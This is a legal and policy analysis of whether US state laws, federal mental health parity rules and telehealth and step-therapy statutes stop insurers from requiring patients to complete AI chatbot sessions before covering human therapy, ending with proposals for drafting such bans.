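Only Colorado's law is aimed directly at payers. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars insurers from covering psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a patient, and bars public programmes from paying for it. The section on public programmes cites the wrong paragraph for its definition of AI, but a court would presumably treat that as a drafting error. If the four sessions are psychotherapy and the plan covers them, the AI-first requirement is illegal in Colorado.

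The act forbids covering AI therapy but doesn't mention requiring it, so a plan could try to avoid the ban by making members complete four sessions on a free app before it will cover human therapy. A regulator could reply that a step the plan requires is part of its coverage, but the outcome is uncertain.

The plan could also call the sessions coaching or assessment. Colorado's existing definition of psychotherapy, which the act borrows, includes diagnosis and assessment, but only in a "professional relationship". An insurer could argue that nobody has a professional relationship with a chatbot. A court would probably reject that argument for treatment, because it would leave the ban with nothing to prohibit, but it might be more willing to accept it for a ten-minute screening questionnaire.

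The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) mainly regulates therapists, who may not let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with a client unless they take part in real time. They may use AI for intake questionnaires if they review the output. The act exempts tools for self-help, coaching, mood tracking, "patient navigation" and similar purposes if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A separate exemption for FDA-authorized products has the same two conditions, so it seems to exclude products the FDA authorized as treatments.

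If an AI-first plan relied on the wellness exemption, its chatbot would have to tell each member that it can't replace clinical care, while the plan refused to cover clinical care until she had used the chatbot. That would be awkward for the plan, but the act doesn't make it illegal.

Illinois's broader law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The act's definition of therapy includes services to "improve" someone's mental health, which could describe many wellness apps.

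The Illinois exemption covers self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot that only an insurer's members can use may not qualify, because it may not count as available to the public. But the insurer could then argue that it isn't offering therapy "to the public" either, so the ban doesn't apply. That argument seems weak for an insurer that sells policies to anyone, and stronger for a plan that covers one company's staff.

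Nevada's law applies mainly to AI suppliers. It also bans claims that an AI can provide mental health care, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). NASW Nevada's guide for social workers, *AI regulation in Nevada*, quotes the main provision, which bars suppliers from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That could cover software that assesses people for depression but might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, since nobody programmed it specifically for therapy. A plan might therefore stay within the law by choosing a less suitable product.

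The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Patients can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act defines these services as involving both therapeutic communication and therapeutic decisions, which are final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An insurer could argue that a chatbot that talks to patients but decides nothing falls outside the definition. The insurer would have more trouble defending a tool that makes the final decision about what care a patient gets.

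Vermont also lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized software. A plan could presumably make such software a first step, but the patient would have to see a professional before using it, as in Lakhan's digital step therapy.

California's SB 903 was the only one of these measures that directly addressed screening. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), a licensed professional would have had to review and approve any AI assessment of how urgently a person needed therapy or what level of therapy they needed. Software could have given patients a standard questionnaire and passed on the score, as long as it made no decision based on that score. The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

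Even SB 903 might not have stopped the four-session rule. It limited what an AI could do without supervision but gave patients no general right to refuse the AI. An insurer could probably have complied by paying clinicians to approve the AI's results.

*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes narrower laws that other states passed in 2026. Maine limits how mental health professionals use AI, and Tennessee bars companies from advertising AI as a licensed professional. Neither law seems likely to stop a payer from requiring patients to use a chatbot first, as long as the payer describes the chatbot honestly.

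### Laws on human review of denials

Another group of laws requires a qualified person to approve an AI's refusal of coverage. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a physician or another qualified clinician. Silverboard and colleagues report that Georgia's SB 544, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets insurers use AI in prior authorization but requires a licensed provider to review and approve any adverse determination. Colorado's HB26-1139 has a similar rule for denials based on medical necessity.

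The four-session rule may never produce a decision of this kind. When a member asks for a therapist, the plan tells her that coverage begins after four AI sessions, as her plan document states. It doesn't tell her that therapy is unnecessary, and no software reviews her case. If she sees a therapist anyway, the plan rejects the bill because she hadn't completed the sessions. It can describe this as applying her contract, not judging her medical needs. Even if the law required a human to sign the rejection, the reviewer would only have to check that she had completed fewer than four sessions.

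California's law and Washington's SB 5395 both cover delays in care, but they probably don't reach an AI-first requirement, even though it clearly delays care. Both laws concern decisions that software makes or drives when an insurer reviews care. SB 5395, for example, prevents insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit services in prior authorization. An AI-first requirement delays care through a rule that people wrote and apply to everyone.

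The enacted text of Colorado's law refers only to denials, not delays, although a summary by the legislature's staff (Chadioun, 2026, in *Health Care and Insurance*) describes the law as covering a "denial or delay".

These laws would matter more if the AI could decide, after four sessions, that a member didn't need a therapist. A clinician would have to approve that decision because it would be a judgment about medical necessity. But a payer could avoid needing that approval by requiring four sessions from everyone, whatever the AI finds, so the laws may encourage the version of the rule that takes the least account of the patient.

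Reporting requirements have a similar gap. Maryland makes insurers report their adverse decisions every quarter, including whether they used AI to make them. A member who gives up after the second session wouldn't appear in those reports.

### Mental health parity

The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act requires plans that cover mental health care to limit it no more strictly than medical and surgical care. Some limits are numerical, such as a cap on visits. Others are rules about how patients get care, which regulators call nonquantitative treatment limitations. The 2013 federal regulations list fail-first policies among them. The four-session rule would almost certainly count as one, even though the Act doesn't mention AI.

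A regulator would then compare the rule with the plan's limits on similar medical care. The regulations divide benefits into six classes: inpatient and outpatient care (each in and out of network), emergency care, and prescription drugs. Therapy visits are usually outpatient care, so the plan would have to compare its AI step with its rules for outpatient medical visits, such as those to a dermatologist or physiotherapist. The plan would need comparable reasons for the step and would have to apply it with comparable strictness. It could not justify the step by citing fail-first rules for migraine drugs, because drugs are in a different class.

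The regulations also include an example very close to this rule. An employer offers a limited number of counselling sessions through an employee assistance programme, and its health plan covers mental health care only after a worker has used them up. The plan has no similar rule for medical care. The regulators concluded that the plan may not impose this requirement. An employer that required workers to use a chatbot first, instead of a counsellor, would be unlikely to have a stronger case.

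An insurer's best defence would be that it also makes medical patients try cheaper outpatient care first, such as six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan for back pain. It would still have to show that it used comparable reasoning for both rules, which could be difficult if it had good trials of physiotherapy but only a vendor's marketing material for the chatbot. The rules also differ because patients with back pain have usually seen a clinician already.

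Parity law would be much less useful against a plan that required an AI visit before all outpatient care, because the law requires only that plans treat mental health patients no worse than other patients. A rule like the German insurers' proposal could therefore satisfy parity law in the United States if a plan applied it evenly.

Parity enforcement is weaker than federal agencies had planned. In September 2024, they adopted tougher rules that would have required plans to collect data on how their limits affected access to care, and to act on material differences. A group representing large employers sued. In May 2025, the agencies said they would not enforce the new parts during the lawsuit or for 18 months after it ends, and that they would reconsider the rules. Their position could change again, so anyone relying on parity will need to check the current one.

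The announcement left in place the 2013 regulations and a later law that requires plans to write an analysis comparing their limits and give it to regulators on request. A regulator can still make a plan justify the four-session rule in writing, but is less likely to find out how many members gave up seeking care because of it.

Parity's big advantage over the state laws is that it applies to self-funded plans, except those of small employers. It also covers most individual insurance and Medicaid managed care. It doesn't cover Medicare, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so their members would have to rely on Medicare's own rules.

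### Telehealth and other older state laws

Some states already protect patients who want to see someone in person. Georgia bars insurers from requiring members to use telemedicine instead of an in-person visit, and Illinois bars them from requiring telehealth when the patient chooses an in-person consultation.

These laws seem to fit, since the member wants to see a therapist in person and the plan requires her to use a screen. But telehealth laws generally define telehealth as care from a health professional at a distance. No professional takes part in an AI session, so an insurer could argue that it isn't requiring telehealth. If that argument succeeded, a plan could require a member to talk to software even though it could not require her to talk to a licensed therapist by video. A judge might be reluctant to accept such a strange result, but it would be safer for legislators to add automated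 services to the definition.

Illinois's ban on step therapy may apply even more directly to an AI-first requirement. Most states' step therapy laws cover only drugs, but Illinois defines step therapy as a plan's requirement that patients use health care services in a set order. If the AI sessions are a health care service, the ban appears to cover a rule that patients complete them before seeing a therapist. An insurer could argue that the sessions are not health care, but it would then have to explain why patients must complete them before receiving care.

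California's limits on waiting times could also restrict an AI-first requirement. Insurers there must generally offer a non-urgent appointment with a therapist within ten business days of a request. If the AI sessions are a week apart, the fourth comes 15 business days after the first, which is past the limit. But if the member can finish all four in one afternoon, the limit may not help her.

### When a ban removes a useful option

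Laws against AI therapy can also hurt people who want it. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada's law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, but the shortage of mental health providers makes its objection serious. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's bill, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

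The Therabot trial suggests that the loss could be real, since people given a monitored chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. Existing providers also have an interest in these laws. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing agency, IDFPR, presents the law as protecting providers' jobs as well as patients. That doesn't make the law wrong, but it is a reason to check whether each restriction helps patients.

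Colorado's payment ban shows the problem most clearly because it treats a patient who wants the AI the same way as one whose plan forces it on her. Suppose a Medicaid patient in a rural county faces a six-month wait for a therapist and would like to try a well-tested therapy chatbot in the meantime. From January, Medicaid cannot pay for it, though a richer neighbor might be able to buy a similar product.

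A legislature could instead ban payers from requiring AI first, while still letting patients choose it. Most of this could be done in one sentence that bars payers from making coverage of a licensed clinician, or the wait for one, depend on whether the patient has used an automated system. The law would also need to limit any extra copayment for human care. Colorado already applies this principle in a narrower case. Under HB26-1195, a therapist may not deny therapy to a client for refusing to let an AI record or transcribe sessions.

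Supporters of stricter bans can reply that a payment ban is easier to enforce than a ban on mandates, because a regulator can look for the payments. If insurers may pay for AI therapy, they have a reason to let their networks of human therapists shrink until the chatbot is the only option without a long wait, and they can do this without requiring anyone to use it. A ban on mandates would therefore work well only in a state that also enforces limits on waiting times for human care. Elsewhere, a payment ban may protect patients better, even though those who would have chosen the AI would lose coverage for it.

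Supporters of a mandate may still object that too few people would choose the AI for waiting lists to get shorter. A state could check this before imposing a mandate by offering the AI with no penalty for refusing it and counting how many people use it.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Some of these state laws may not last. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to override state laws that conflict with it.

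An executive order can't repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override. The administration still favours light regulation. In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met the president and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

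Illinois's and Nevada's restrictions on AI therapy would be obvious targets of a federal override because they single out AI. Colorado's ban on insurance coverage might be safer because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under that act, a federal law generally doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still override Colorado's ban, but it would probably have to make that intention clear.

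Parity is federal law, so an override aimed at state AI laws would not affect it. Georgia's telehealth law and Illinois's ban on step therapy would probably stay in force too, because neither singles out AI.

State legislators therefore have a practical reason not to mention AI in the law. They could bar payers from requiring any automated or self-guided service before covering care from a licensed clinician. The ban would apply to chatbots, online courses and whatever replaces them, and would be harder to attack as an AI law. It would also stop payers from requiring an ordinary self-help workbook first. A state that wants to keep stepped care could let payers require a first step that a clinician has recommended after assessing the patient.
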